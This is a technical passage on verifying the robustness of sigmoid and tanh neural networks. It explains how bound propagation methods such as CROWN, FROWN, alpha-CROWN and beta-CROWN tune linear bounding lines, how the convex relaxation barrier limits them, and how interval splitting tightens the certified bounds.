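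CROWN uses the same lines for every target. FROWN, by Lyu and colleagues, solves a separate optimization problem for each target, so the number of parameters grows quickly. A network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons has 3.75 million pairs of a target neuron and an earlier neuron whose lines it uses. The number of parameters can be higher, because each pair can involve an upper and a lower line and each target needs an upper and a lower bound. For their widest networks, Lyu and colleagues tuned the neurons of a layer in groups, with a setting that trades tightness for speed.

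### Why the search can miss the best lines

With one hidden layer, gradient ascent reliably finds the best lines because the certified bound is a concave function of their slopes and has no local maximum below the global one. The coefficients A are the output weights, which don't change during tuning, and the slopes enter the bound linearly except in two concave terms. The first, −ε‖A₀‖₁, accounts for the worst input. The second comes from the intercepts, and it is concave because the lowest valid intercept of an upper line is a convex function of its slope and has a negative coefficient.

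Lyu and colleagues prove that the problem is generally non-convex for networks of more than two layers, counting the output layer. With two hidden layers, backward propagation multiplies the slopes of one layer by those of the other, and a product s₁s₂ is neither convex nor concave. Halfway between (s₁, s₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), the product is 0.25, above its value of 0 at both ends. Halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), it is also 0.25, but this is below the average of its end values, 0 and 1. The later intervals also depend on the earlier lines, and a coefficient can change sign during tuning, which forces the verifier to switch from a neuron's lower line to its upper line. Gradient steps can therefore stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

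The choice of tangent points affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it is correct. Every tangent point in its valid range gives a valid line, so the certified bound after any number of search steps is a true lower bound on h. The verifier can therefore stop as soon as the bound exceeds zero or time runs out, without showing that the search has converged.

### Tightness for the whole network

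The least-area rule is one of several ways to define a tight line at a single neuron. The verifier DeepCert makes the upper and lower lines parallel in some cases. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, tested three sets of fixed rules on 20 sigmoid networks, with 100 images each. The least-area rule, used by the verifier VeriNet, gave the largest average certified radius on 13 networks, and DeepCert's rule did on the other seven. The two usually differed by about 1%.

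They propose to judge the lines by their effect on the output instead. In their definition, a set of lines is network-wise tightest if no other valid set gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output. This is the same objective that FROWN and α-CROWN pursue by gradient steps. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The difference between the two class scores simplifies to

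h = 7σ(z₂) − σ(z₁).

Both neurons have the interval [−2, 2]. The least-area lines give a certified bound of about −0.08, so the proof fails. Tangents at the ends of the interval enclose far more area, but they give a bound of about 0.16, which proves the property. (The paper reports 0.177 because it rounds the slope.) Tuned lines give a bound of 0.307.

All three results follow from the worst input, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the bound is lowest and the neurons' inputs are z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −2. The second neuron has the large coefficient, so its lower line should be exact at −2, as the tangent at the left endpoint is. The first neuron's upper line should be as low as possible at zero, which the least-area line is. The tuned solution combines these two lines, so applying one rule to both neurons would not have produced it. The true minimum of h is 0.334. The remaining gap of 0.027 is the height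 of the first neuron's line above the curve at zero, and no valid upper line on [−2, 2] is lower there.

For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues find the best lines with a gradient search from random tangent points. They consider this search impractical for deeper networks because it is non-convex, and their tool NeWise uses a fixed rule for those networks. The rule takes the tangent at the right endpoint as the upper line and the tangent at the left endpoint as the lower line, or the chord where the tangent would be invalid. These lines never overestimate the range of the neuron's output.

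They prove that this rule is the best possible for monotonic networks in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input affects all first-layer neurons in the same direction. Every neuron then reaches its minimum at the same corner of the box. The lower lines are all exact at that corner, so the certified bound on each class score is also exact. On one such network, with five layers of 100 neurons each, the average certified radius was 0.0091, compared with 0.0071 for both VeriNet and DeepCert.

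The guarantee covers only individual class scores. A tighter robustness proof bounds the difference between two scores, and the subtraction introduces negative weights. In an ordinary network with weights of both signs, different neurons reach their extremes at different inputs, so endpoint tangents are just another guess about where the error will matter.

### A search over two numbers

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tunes the lines for the output bound without gradients. It sets all of a network's tangent points with two numbers, a starting point and a multiplier. For an upper line, the search begins at the starting point, say 0.5, and keeps multiplying by, say, 1.2 until the tangent is valid. Neurons with different intervals stop at different points. A general-purpose optimizer called SMAC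 selects the two numbers, using 150 trials for each image. In each trial, it tries a pair, records the certified bound, and updates a statistical model of how the bound depends on the pair. It then uses the model to choose the next pair.

On sigmoid networks, König and colleagues compared the two-number search against CROWN with α-tuning, which uses a gradient search to adjust the lines of every neuron. They tested three networks at four values of ε each, with 100 images per setting. The two-number search gave a higher average bound in ten of the twelve settings and roughly the same one in the other two, so the gradient search, in its default configuration, had evidently left room for improvement.

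Few of these gains produced new proofs. In total, the number of verified cases rose from 235 to 242 out of 1,200. The largest improvement in the average bound, from −15.6 to −5.5 on a CIFAR-10 network, added only one verified image because most of the bounds were still far below zero. A smaller improvement, from −6.7 to −5.9 on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network at the smallest ε, added three verified images. For tanh, the baseline had no tuning, and the search raised the number of verified cases from 17 to 18 out of 400.

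One pair of results on the MNIST network suggests that both searches can stop far from the best lines. The tuned baseline had an average bound of −5.2 at ε = 0.3 but a worse one, −9.5, at ε = 0.12. The two-number search also did worse at 0.12, with −8.6 against −4.2 at 0.3. The box at 0.12 lies inside the box at 0.3, so any bound that holds at 0.3 also holds at 0.12, and a perfect search would do at least as well at 0.12. Unless the published figures contain an error, both methods missed better lines at 0.12.

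### How much tuning adds without splitting

In 2019, Lyu and colleagues' experiments with FROWN gave an early measure of how much tuning can help verify sigmoid networks. They used binary search to find the largest ε that each method could certify on each image, then averaged over the images. The first three networks in this table diagnose faults in electric motors and have 20 neurons per layer, while the others classify CIFAR-10 images and have 2,048 per layer.

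| Sigmoid network | CROWN's radius | FROWN's radius | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor diagnosis, 4 layers | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 39% |
| Motor diagnosis, 8 layers | 0.0858 | 0.1618 | 89% |
| Motor diagnosis, 12 layers | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.0069 | 0.0082 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0029 | 0.0035 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 38% |

Tuning helps more in deeper networks, where an error in an early line can widen the intervals of more later layers. It also helped sigmoid networks more than ReLU networks of the same sizes. The increases for ReLU were 11% to 25% on motor diagnosis and 1% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

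Lyu and colleagues also tried linear programming with up to three fixed lines on each side of every sigmoid. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, this raised the average radius from CROWN's 0.0156 to 0.0177 and took 1,319 seconds per image. FROWN reached 0.0186 in 13 seconds on the same processor, so tuning a few lines worked better than adding more fixed ones. With seven layers, the linear programmes had not finished after 10,000 seconds, while FROWN took 42. The linear programmes sometimes gave a smaller radius than plain CROWN, which Lyu and colleagues attributed to the solver not converging or to the random choice of images.

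In 2026, Kern and colleagues counted how many more properties α-CROWN and SLiR can prove at a given ε after tuning, which a larger average radius doesn't show. Each tool first used its starting lines and then took 20 gradient steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones. The sigmoid and tanh networks have six layers of 500 neurons and classify MNIST digits. The other networks are convolutional. Swish is the function z σ(z). Each entry is the number of images verified out of 100, before and after tuning.

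| Network | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, MNIST | 27 → 33 | 29 → 33 |
| Tanh, MNIST | 10 → 20 | 16 → 21 |
| GELU, MNIST | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| Swish, MNIST | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 11 → 14 | 20 → 21 |
| Swish, CIFAR-10 | 2 → 5 | 23 → 23 |

Tuning doubled the number of proofs α-CROWN found on the tanh network, but it was much slower. The total time for all images rose from 19 to 3,579 seconds. On the sigmoid network it rose from 16 to 3,185 seconds, an increase of nearly nine minutes for each of the six additional proofs. These runs used four processor cores and no GPU, so the absolute times are much longer than they need to be. The 40 tuning steps help explain the ratio of almost 200, since each step requires a round of propagation and a gradient computation.

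SLiR's gains from tuning vary with the activation function. On MNIST, tuning raised the number of verified images from 23 to 32 for LogLog, which is S-shaped like sigmoid and tanh. For functions that resemble ReLU, such as GELU, Swish and ELU, it added at most three images. This is probably because an S-shaped function often has two movable lines on an interval that crosses zero, while a ReLU-like function usually has a fixed chord on top. Tuning also added seven images for AtanSq, arctan(z)² − z, which is neither S-shaped nor ReLU-like.

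### When the starting line matters more

For tanh, SLiR's starting lines verified six more images than α-CROWN's. SLiR needed 201 seconds to find and propagate them, a small fraction of the time α-CROWN spent on tuning. After tuning, the difference shrank to one image. Both tools tune nearly the same family of lines for tanh, so a poor start mostly makes tuning take longer, provided the verifier runs enough steps to make up for it.

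For Swish, α-CROWN verified 47 MNIST images with tuned lines, while SLiR verified 76 with untuned ones. More tuning steps would probably not close this gap. α-CROWN has no rule for Swish, so it treats the function as the product of z and σ(z) and bounds it as if the two factors could vary independently. This adds error to every line it can reach. SLiR bounds Swish as a single function, as do SOL and LinSyn, two earlier methods that draw lines of small area and don't tune them. SOL and LinSyn also verified 76 images each.

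Tuning can barely change the lines when the intervals are narrow. On [−2, 2], the slope of a tight upper line for sigmoid can be anything from 0.105 to 0.204. On [−0.2, 0.2], it can only range from about 0.2475 to 0.2494. Kern and colleagues suggest that this is why tuning did so little on their CIFAR-10 networks, where it verified at most two more images than SLiR's own starting lines for any of the six activation functions. These tests allowed each pixel to change by 1/255, compared with 8/255 for MNIST.

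Whether tuning helps can also depend on the choice of parameter. When Kern and colleagues tuned LogLog's slopes directly, without the sigmoid conversion that keeps them within their limits, the count on MNIST rose from 23 to only 24 instead of 32. It reached 25 with the conversion but wider limits than the convex hull allows.

Even the best combination of starting lines and tuning left many images undecided. For the GELU network on CIFAR-10, attacks found no counterexample for 60 of the 100 images, and SLiR proved 21 of those 60 robust. Some of the other 39 may have counterexamples that the attacks missed, and a better search might prove a few more robust.

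## The limit that tuned lines cannot pass

Even a perfect search over bounding lines can fail to prove a true property. For given pre-activation intervals, no choice of lines can raise the certified bound above a limit set by a relaxation that replaces each activation function with its envelopes. This limit can lie below the true minimum of h.

The upper envelope of a function on an interval is the lowest concave function that stays on or above it. The lower envelope is the highest convex function that stays on or below it. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper envelope is the stretched string that SLiR uses to limit its slopes. It is straight from z = −2 to z = 0.917 and then follows the curve. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the region between the two envelopes is the smallest convex region containing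 the curve.

Now let each neuron's output v take any value between the envelopes at its weighted sum z, while z stays in [l, u] and the linear layers stay exact. The minimum of h over this relaxed network is the envelope bound, and

certified bound from any valid lines ≤ envelope bound ≤ true minimum of h.

The second inequality holds because the relaxation permits everything the real network can do. The first one takes two steps.

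### The linear programme behind a set of lines

Once the verifier has fixed one lower and one upper line for each neuron, minimising h subject to s_L z + t_L ≤ v ≤ s_U z + t_U and l ≤ z ≤ u is a linear programme. Each substitution in backward bound propagation uses only these inequalities, so the certified bound cannot exceed the programme's minimum.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the verifier uses the same lines to compute every interval and the output bound, a condition they call self-consistency. CROWN meets this condition. Passing the worst input forward through the lines that produced the certified bound gives values of z and v at which h equals that bound. If these values satisfy all the constraints, the programme's minimum is no higher than the bound. They could violate a constraint only if some z left its interval, where the lower line may cross above the upper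 one. This cannot happen if the same lines also produced the intervals.

Tuning usually gives each target its own lines, which violates the condition. The programme's minimum can then be higher than the certified bound, as Lyu and colleagues observed. A solver that needs more computation can therefore give a tighter bound than bound propagation with the same lines, but only when the lines differ between targets.

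The second step uses the fact that a straight line is both convex and concave, so a valid lower line can never rise above the lower envelope, and a valid upper line can never fall below the upper envelope. Every point feasible in the envelope relaxation is therefore also feasible in the linear programme, whose minimum is no higher than the envelope bound. This limit holds for every choice of lines, and Salman and colleagues call it the convex relaxation barrier.

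### Lines that reach the limit

Suitable lines reach the limit exactly. At the minimum of the envelope relaxation, each neuron has some weighted sum z\*. The lines that reach the limit are supporting lines, which touch the envelope at z\* and stay on the valid side of it. In the one-neuron example with h(x) = 0.15x − σ(x), z\* is 1.491 and the supporting line is the tangent at that point, which gave the best certified bound.

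Replacing every envelope with its supporting line permits more values of v but leaves the minimum unchanged. If the linear programme had a better point, moving a small fraction τ of the way from the old minimum towards it would lower h in proportion to τ. The point reached would violate the envelope constraints by at most a constant times τ², because a smooth envelope separates from its tangent only at that rate. Salman and colleagues prove that loosening the constraints by a small amount lowers the minimum by at most a constant times that amount. For small enough τ, the decrease in h would exceed this limit, so no better point exists.

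Their general result is strong duality, which means that minimising h over the relaxed network gives the same value as maximising the bound over a set of multipliers. For each neuron, choosing the multipliers amounts to choosing a slope, with the intercept set to its best value. The result also covers corners where many supporting lines touch the same point, such as the one in ReLU's lower envelope.

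The textbook proof of strong duality needs a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and a relaxed network may not have one. In one of Salman and colleagues' examples, the interval of a later neuron forces an earlier output to its maximum. Splitting can create such cases. Salman and colleagues' proof needs only envelopes with limited steepness, which is at most 1/4 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh.

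Reaching the limit may require a line that is not tight, because bound propagation does not enforce the intervals. A search restricted to tight lines, like FROWN's, can therefore stop slightly below the envelope bound.

### A single neuron loses nothing

A single neuron with a linear term has no relaxation gap. For any number c, let m be the minimum of σ(z) + cz on [l, u]. The line m − cz never exceeds σ on this interval, so it never exceeds the lower envelope either, and the envelope plus cz is at least m. The minimum of the envelope plus cz is also at most m, because the envelope never exceeds σ. The two minima are therefore equal. The same argument works for −σ(z) and the upper envelope.

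The argument extends to any number of neurons whose weighted sums can vary independently, since the verifier can minimise each neuron's contribution separately.

The same limit applies to an earlier line of work that used duality directly on the network with its true activation functions instead of their envelopes. The multipliers separate the problem into one small minimisation per neuron, each of the activation function plus a linear term, and replacing the function with its envelope changes none of these minima. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual problems with and without the envelopes have the same maximum, and they list sigmoid and tanh among the functions covered.

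### Neurons that share inputs

The envelope bound can fall below the true minimum when several neurons depend on the same inputs. In the example from NeWise, h = 7σ(z₂) − σ(z₁), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Tuning raised the certified bound to 0.307, which equals the envelope bound, but the true minimum of h is 0.334.

Both minima occur at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where z₂ = −2 and z₁ = 0. At that input σ(z₁) is 0.5, but the upper envelope allows 0.527. This is a weighted average of the sigmoid's values at z₁ = −2 and z₁ = 0.917, with weights 0.31 and 0.69. Neither value of z₁ is possible when z₂ = −2, because the only input that gives z₂ = −2 makes z₁ zero. The envelopes don't include this constraint because each is computed for one neuron alone.

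With a single neuron, averaging does not lower the minimum, because the average of several values is never lower than the lowest of them. When neurons share inputs, the relaxation can average over different points for each neuron, and there may be no real input that produces the resulting combination.

### α-sig

*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* aims to reach this limit for sigmoid by tuning slopes. Its method, α-sig, has the same touching points as SLiR's formula, but expressed as z = ± arccosh(1/(2s) − 1), where s is the line's slope. The sign is plus for an upper line and minus for a lower one.

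The largest useful slope for each neuron has no closed-form formula, so α-sig approximates sigmoid near a guess by a parabola, solves the resulting quadratic equation, and repeats from the new point. It then tunes the slopes with the same kind of loop as α-CROWN. Treating the intercepts as separate variables and correcting them after each step worked less well in initial tests.

The experiments bounded the sum of the outputs of random networks with four sigmoid layers and inputs between −1 and 1. α-sig and α-CROWN each took 300 steps. The table gives the lowest and highest difference between their bounds across five networks, as a percentage of the size of α-CROWN's bound. Positive numbers mean α-sig's bound was tighter. In the first column all five networks have large weights, and in the second the weights shrink from one network to the next.

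| Neurons per layer | Large weights | Shrinking weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −33.0% to +17.9% | −31.8% to +8.0% |
| 10 | −2.7% to +28.1% | −28.1% to +14.6% |
| 50 | +0.5% to +1.3% | −9.6% to +0.8% |
| 100 | +0.5% to +0.7% | −1.6% to +0.4% |
| 500 | about +1.0% | +0.03% to +1.1% |
| 1,000 | +0.1% to +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.8% |

On the largest networks, α-sig always beat α-CROWN, but by at most about 1%. It was also much faster, averaging 0.1 seconds against 37 with five neurons per layer, and 10 seconds against 83 with 1,000. α-CROWN's time hardly changed between 5 and 100 neurons, so much of it was probably fixed overhead.

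α-sig's losses mostly come from its intervals. It took them from interval propagation, which pushes the two ends of each range forward one layer at a time and ignores how neurons depend on each other. α-CROWN computes its own intervals, and with small weights these were apparently much better. The best lines on a loose interval can be worse than mediocre lines on a narrow one, because the envelope bound itself depends on the intervals.

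The experiments did not calculate the envelope bound separately, so they do not show how close α-sig came to it. But α-sig's bounds leveled off smoothly at what looked like a global maximum.

### Why the search over slopes often works

Strong duality helps explain this behaviour. In a deep network, the certified bound is generally not a concave function of the slopes. For each neuron, the dual problem instead uses the slope times A, the coefficient of the neuron's output. This product is the coefficient that the line passes back to the weighted sum. With fixed intervals, the bound is concave in these products at any network depth.

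If no A is zero and no slope is at the end of its range, small changes in the slopes can produce any small change in the products, so a local maximum under these conditions is global. The search can still get stuck where an A is zero, because that neuron's slope then has no effect, or where the permitted range excludes a useful slope. It can also run out of steps.

For functions such as sigmoid and tanh, Salman and colleagues recommend solving the dual problem instead of minimising over the relaxed network, because the envelopes are awkward to write as constraints. The dual is unconstrained and gives a valid bound no matter when the solver stops.

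### When the intervals move

The limit described so far assumes fixed intervals, but α-CROWN also tunes the lines used to compute those intervals. This let Xu and colleagues obtain a better bound than a linear programme built on untuned intervals. An ordinary linear solver cannot do the same, because treating the interval ends as variables would make the programme nonlinear.

Letting the intervals change during tuning raises the limit but does not remove it. The first layer's intervals are exact. Given those, no choice of lines gives narrower intervals for the second layer than the envelope relaxation does, and the same holds for each later layer. Solving the relaxation exactly for every interval and then for the output therefore gives the highest bound that tuning can reach. However, the concavity in the dual variables holds only while the intervals are fixed.

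For ReLU, a linear programme can calculate this limit, because each envelope consists of three straight lines. Lyu and colleagues used these lines for their ReLU networks, but for sigmoid they used a few fixed lines that only approximate its curved envelope. The table shows the average certified radius on the motor diagnosis networks.

| Network | FROWN | Linear programmes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 4 layers | 0.2247 | 0.2269 |
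| ReLU, 8 layers | 0.2365 | 0.2526 |
| ReLU, 12 layers | 0.2496 | 0.2740 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers | 0.1418 | 0.1388 |
| Sigmoid, 8 layers | 0.1618 | 0.1626 |
| Sigmoid, 12 layers | 0.1510 | 0.1081 |

On the ReLU networks, FROWN's radius was 1% below the limit with four layers and 9% below it with twelve. The linear programmes do not give the limit for the sigmoid networks, and FROWN did better than they did in two of the three cases. The low figure for twelve sigmoid layers may also be due to solver problems.

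Salman and colleagues measured how much the final limit matters, again for ReLU. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples from MNIST. At ε = 0.1, a fast method with fixed lines proved robustness for 29% of the test images, and the exact envelope relaxation proved it for 38%. A mixed-integer solver, which does not relax the neurons, proved it for 66% with an hour per problem. More than a quarter of the images were therefore robust, but no tuning of the lines could prove it.

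The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size trained to be easy to verify with relaxed bounds. There the relaxation proved 83% at the same ε, and the exact answer was 86%. The theorem applies equally to sigmoid and tanh, but these percentages are weak evidence of how large the gap is for them.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

A verifier can pass the limit without splitting if it uses constraints that involve several neurons together. In the NeWise example, z₁ and z₂ always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, a diamond with half the area of the square that the two intervals allow. On this diamond, the outputs v₁ = σ(z₁) and v₂ = σ(z₂) satisfy

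v₁ ≤ 2.4v₂ + 0.214.

So 7v₂ − v₁ ≥ 4.6v₂ − 0.214. Since v₂ is at least 0.119, the lower bound is 0.334, which is the true minimum. The constraint does not follow from either neuron's own envelopes, because it depends on which pairs of weighted sums can occur together.

PRIMA (2022) computes joint constraints for many small, overlapping groups of neurons and supports sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. The amount of computation grows quickly because a wide layer contains so many possible groups. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate joint constraints for only a small set of neurons and use ordinary tunable lines for the rest. They choose the set with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide which neuron to split. These rules are already meant to find neurons where separate relaxation loses a lot of precision.

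Their method repeats this selection and tightening until it finds a proof or meets a stopping condition. They prove that the resulting bounds are valid and never looser than those of the single-neuron method they start from. With this method added, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, and its running time fell by 17%. The framework allows any activation function. The gains are relative to standard Marabou, so they do not show how joint constraints compare with a GPU verifier that tunes bounds and splits intervals.

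Another approach is to replace the box of intervals with a region that fits the possible weighted sums more closely. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the looseness of a bound into functional loss, which comes from using poor lines over the chosen region, and geometric loss, which comes from choosing a region that is too large. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss within a ReLU layer, for the same reason that a single neuron loses nothing, so all of its loss there is geometric.

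The geometric loss is especially large when the permitted inputs form a Euclidean ball instead of a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues therefore keep the exact image of the previous layer's region under the weights and tune the lines over it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods without any splitting.

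Their method can handle other input shapes, including boxes, but its formulas are for ReLU networks. Sigmoid and tanh networks have the same geometric loss, as the diamond in the NeWise example illustrates. To use the method on these networks, a verifier would need new formulas for valid lines over the smaller regions.

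## What splitting an interval changes

Splitting raises the envelope bound, which tuning cannot exceed, because it narrows the pre-activation intervals. The envelopes are closer to the curve on a narrower interval.

### The worse of two bounds

To split a neuron with the interval [l, u], the verifier picks a point p between l and u. One subproblem contains the inputs for which the neuron's weighted sum z is in [l, p], and the other contains those for which z is in [p, u]. Every allowed input belongs to at least one of them. If the verifier proves h(x) ≥ B₁ in the first subproblem and h(x) ≥ B₂ in the second, then

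h(x) ≥ min(B₁, B₂) for every x in C.

The certified bound after a split is therefore the worse of the two parts' bounds. Xu and colleagues use the same rule for any number of subproblems. A split that improves the bound for only one part does not change the overall bound, although the verifier can discard the improved part if its bound is now above zero.

Lines that are valid on [l, u] are also valid on each part, so if a verifier keeps them as candidates, splitting never loosens the bounds it computes. A fixed rule that redraws the lines for each part does not guarantee this.

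### Two neurons that cancel

Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2 and two sigmoid neurons whose weighted sums are both x. The output quantity is

h(x) = σ(z₁) − σ(z₂).

Because z₁ = z₂ = x, the two neurons cancel and h is zero everywhere. Bound propagation doesn't capture this cancellation because it bounds each neuron separately, using a lower line for the first and an upper line for the second.

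If the lines are the tangents at the endpoints, 0.105x + 0.329 below and 0.105x + 0.671 above, the slopes cancel and the certified bound is −0.342. Tuning moves the tangent points to −0.917 and 0.917, which gives the lines 0.204x + 0.4727 and 0.204x + 0.5273 and a bound of −0.055. No further tuning can improve this bound, because at x = 0 every valid lower line on [−2, 2] is at or below 0.4727 and every valid upper line is at or above 0.5273.

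Now cut the range of x at zero, which cuts both neurons' intervals as well. On [0, 2] the lower line is the chord, 0.1904x + 0.5. The best upper line is the tangent parallel to it, 0.1904x + 0.5409, which touches the curve at 1.068. The bound on this part is −0.041, and by symmetry it is the same on [−2, 0]. Further cuts into equal parts give these certified bounds:

| Number of parts | Width of each | With endpoint tangents | With the best tangents |
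|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.342 | −0.055 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.171 | −0.041 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.045 | −0.012 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.012 | −0.0030 |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.0030 | −0.00075 |

With endpoint tangents, it takes a split into four parts to do better than tuned lines on the whole interval. CROWN's fixed rule happens to choose the best lines on [−2, 2], so a real verifier would start with better bounds than endpoint tangents give. In the later rows of the table, using the best tangents helps about as much as halving every part once more.

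Where the interval is split also matters. Splitting the interval of x at 1 instead of 0 leaves the bound at −0.055, because the part [−2, 1] still contains both tuned tangent points and the lines there cannot get closer together.

### How fast the gap closes

The first cut in the table reduces the error by only a quarter, while the later ones reduce it almost fourfold. The fourfold rate comes from the curvature. Suppose a part has width w and no inflection point inside it, and the second derivative of the activation function never exceeds M in size. The distance between the curve and its chord at z is then at most

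M (z − l)(u − z) / 2.

The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4, so the gap is at most M w²/8. Halving w divides this limit by four.

M is about 0.096 for sigmoid, at z = ±1.317, and about 0.77 for tanh, at z = ±0.658. For sigmoid with four parts of width 1, the formula gives a maximum gap of 0.0120, and the actual worst gap is 0.0116. With two parts of width 2, the formula gives 0.048, and the actual worst gap is 0.041. The formula does not describe the first cut well because the uncut interval contains the inflection point. Two parallel lines already fit the whole S fairly closely there, so replacing them with chords and tangents reduces the gap less.

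The limit on a tangent's distance from the curve is also quadratic in w, but the constant depends on where the tangent touches. A tangent at one end of the part can be up to M w²/2 away from the curve at the other end, four times the limit for the chord. A tangent at the midpoint is at most M w²/8 away at either end. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, prove that the midpoint tangent encloses the least area whenever it is valid and the chord is not. In the two-neuron example, the midpoint tangent gives −0.047 on [0, 2] and the best tangent gives −0.041. On [1, 2], they give −0.0119 and −0.0116. Once the parts are narrow, tuning can improve very little on a good fixed rule at the neurons that the verifier has split.

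Splitting shrinks the gap but never reduces it to zero. To bring the gap below a margin δ, the parts can be at most √(8δ/M) wide, so their number grows in proportion to 1/√δ. For δ = 0.001 on [−2, 2], 14 equal parts are enough for sigmoid, and tanh needs 40. Proving a property that holds by a tiny margin can therefore take a very long search, and a property whose true minimum is exactly zero may never be proved. For this reason, Henriksen and Lomuscio claim completeness only for ReLU networks. For sigmoid and tanh they claim soundness, meaning that any proof their verifier finds is correct.

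### New lines to tune

Splitting an interval at zero also changes which lines the verifier can tune, because the ranges that Lyu and colleagues give for intervals on one side of zero now apply. In the right-hand part of [−2, 2], the upper line for sigmoid can touch the curve anywhere from 0 to 2 instead of only from 0.917, so its slope can reach 0.25 instead of 0.204. The lower line is fixed as the chord. In the left-hand part, the lower line is tunable and the upper line is the chord. Each subproblem therefore has one unrestricted line for the split neuron instead of two restricted ones, and the verifier can tune the two subproblems separately.

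Splitting an interval can improve the bound even when the best tangent point was already allowed. In the two-neuron example, the best tangent on [0, 2] touches at 1.068, which was allowed before the first split. That split helps because the lower line moves up to the chord. The best tangent on [0, 1] touches at 0.565, which was not allowed until the second split.

Splitting helps lopsided intervals more. On [−3, 1], the only tight upper line is the chord, which passes through 0.560 at z = 0, where the curve is at 0.5. After a split at zero, the left part's upper line meets the curve at z = 0, and the right part's upper line can be a tangent at any point from 0 to 1 instead of a fixed chord.

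### Cutting only one neuron

In a deep network, the verifier usually cuts one hidden neuron's interval and leaves the input box alone, which can be weaker, as the example shows. If the verifier cuts the first neuron's interval at zero and leaves the second's at [−2, 2], the part with z₁ ≥ 0 still reaches −0.041, because the chord and the parallel tangent are both available. In the part with z₁ ≤ 0, the second neuron's upper line cannot be lower than 0.340 at x = −0.917, where the curve is at 0.286. This difference of 0.055 leaves the certified bound unchanged.

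The verifier could avoid this by recomputing the second neuron's interval, since z₁ ≤ 0 implies z₂ ≤ 0 in this network. But that takes extra propagation passes for every neuron whose interval it updates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Beta-CROWN* that recomputing all the intervals in every subproblem took too much computation. They update only the interval of the neuron they split, which gives looser bounds but lets the verifier examine many more subproblems in the same time. This worked better on most of their models. Shi and colleagues do the same for general nonlinear functions, so their verifier would have to split the second neuron's interval too before its result on the example improved.

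### How β multipliers carry the cut

Even with both neurons split, the new linear bounds alone do not restrict bound propagation to the subproblem's inputs. The final step still minimises over the whole input box, so the minimum may fall at an input that belongs to the other subproblem.

Wang and colleagues correct this with a multiplier for each split. In the subproblem with z ≥ p, the quantity β(z − p) is never negative if β ≥ 0, so

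h(x) ≥ h(x) − β(z − p).

The verifier bounds the right-hand side over the full box. At inputs outside the subproblem, z is below p, so the extra term raises the value. With a suitable β, these inputs no longer determine the minimum. For the subproblem with z ≤ p, the verifier subtracts β(p − z) instead.

This needs only a small change to backward propagation. After the verifier has replaced σ(z_k) with bounding lines, it adds the multipliers to the coefficients of the weighted sums:

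A_{k−1} = (A_k⁺ S_L + A_k⁻ S_U + β_k D_k) W_k.

Here the row β_k contains one multiplier for each neuron in layer k. The diagonal matrix D_k has entry −1 for a neuron kept above its cut, +1 for one kept below it, and 0 for one that isn't split. The constant term changes by −β_k D_k p_k, where p_k lists the cut points. Wang and colleagues derived the method for ReLU, where every cut is at zero, so the constant term doesn't change. Shi and colleagues use it for cuts at other points.

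Take the subproblem of the example in which both neurons are above zero, and use the chord below and the tangent at 2 above. The linear bound is

0.0854x − 0.1708.

Over the box from −2 to 2, the linear lower bound has a minimum of −0.342, the same as before any split. This minimum occurs at x = −2, which this subproblem excludes. Setting β = 0.0854 for the first neuron cancels the term in x and raises the minimum to −0.171.

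Tuning could have achieved more here without β by choosing the tangent parallel to the chord, but that does not always work. If 0.3x were added to the output, the output's true minimum for x ≥ 0 would be zero. But no tangent to the curve on [0, 2] gives a bound above −0.481, because the linear bound keeps decreasing as x goes below zero. With the tangent at zero and β = 0.2404, the bound is exactly zero.

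Subtracting βz₁ has the same effect as replacing the first neuron's chord with a flatter line that meets it at z₁ = 0 but is not tight. This line is valid because it is below the chord on [0, 2], but a search restricted to tight lines excludes it. The multiplier is more general because it also works when the neuron's output coefficient is zero and its bounding lines have no effect on the result.

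Every multiplier β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and β = 0 recovers CROWN's bound. With the lines and intervals fixed, the bound is concave in the multipliers, so gradient steps can find the best values. The verifier sets any negative multiplier to zero. In practice, it tunes α and β together. Wang and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with fixed intervals, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear programme with the split constraints. A propagation pass with given multipliers requires the same order of computation as one in CROWN.

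### Subproblems that contain no inputs

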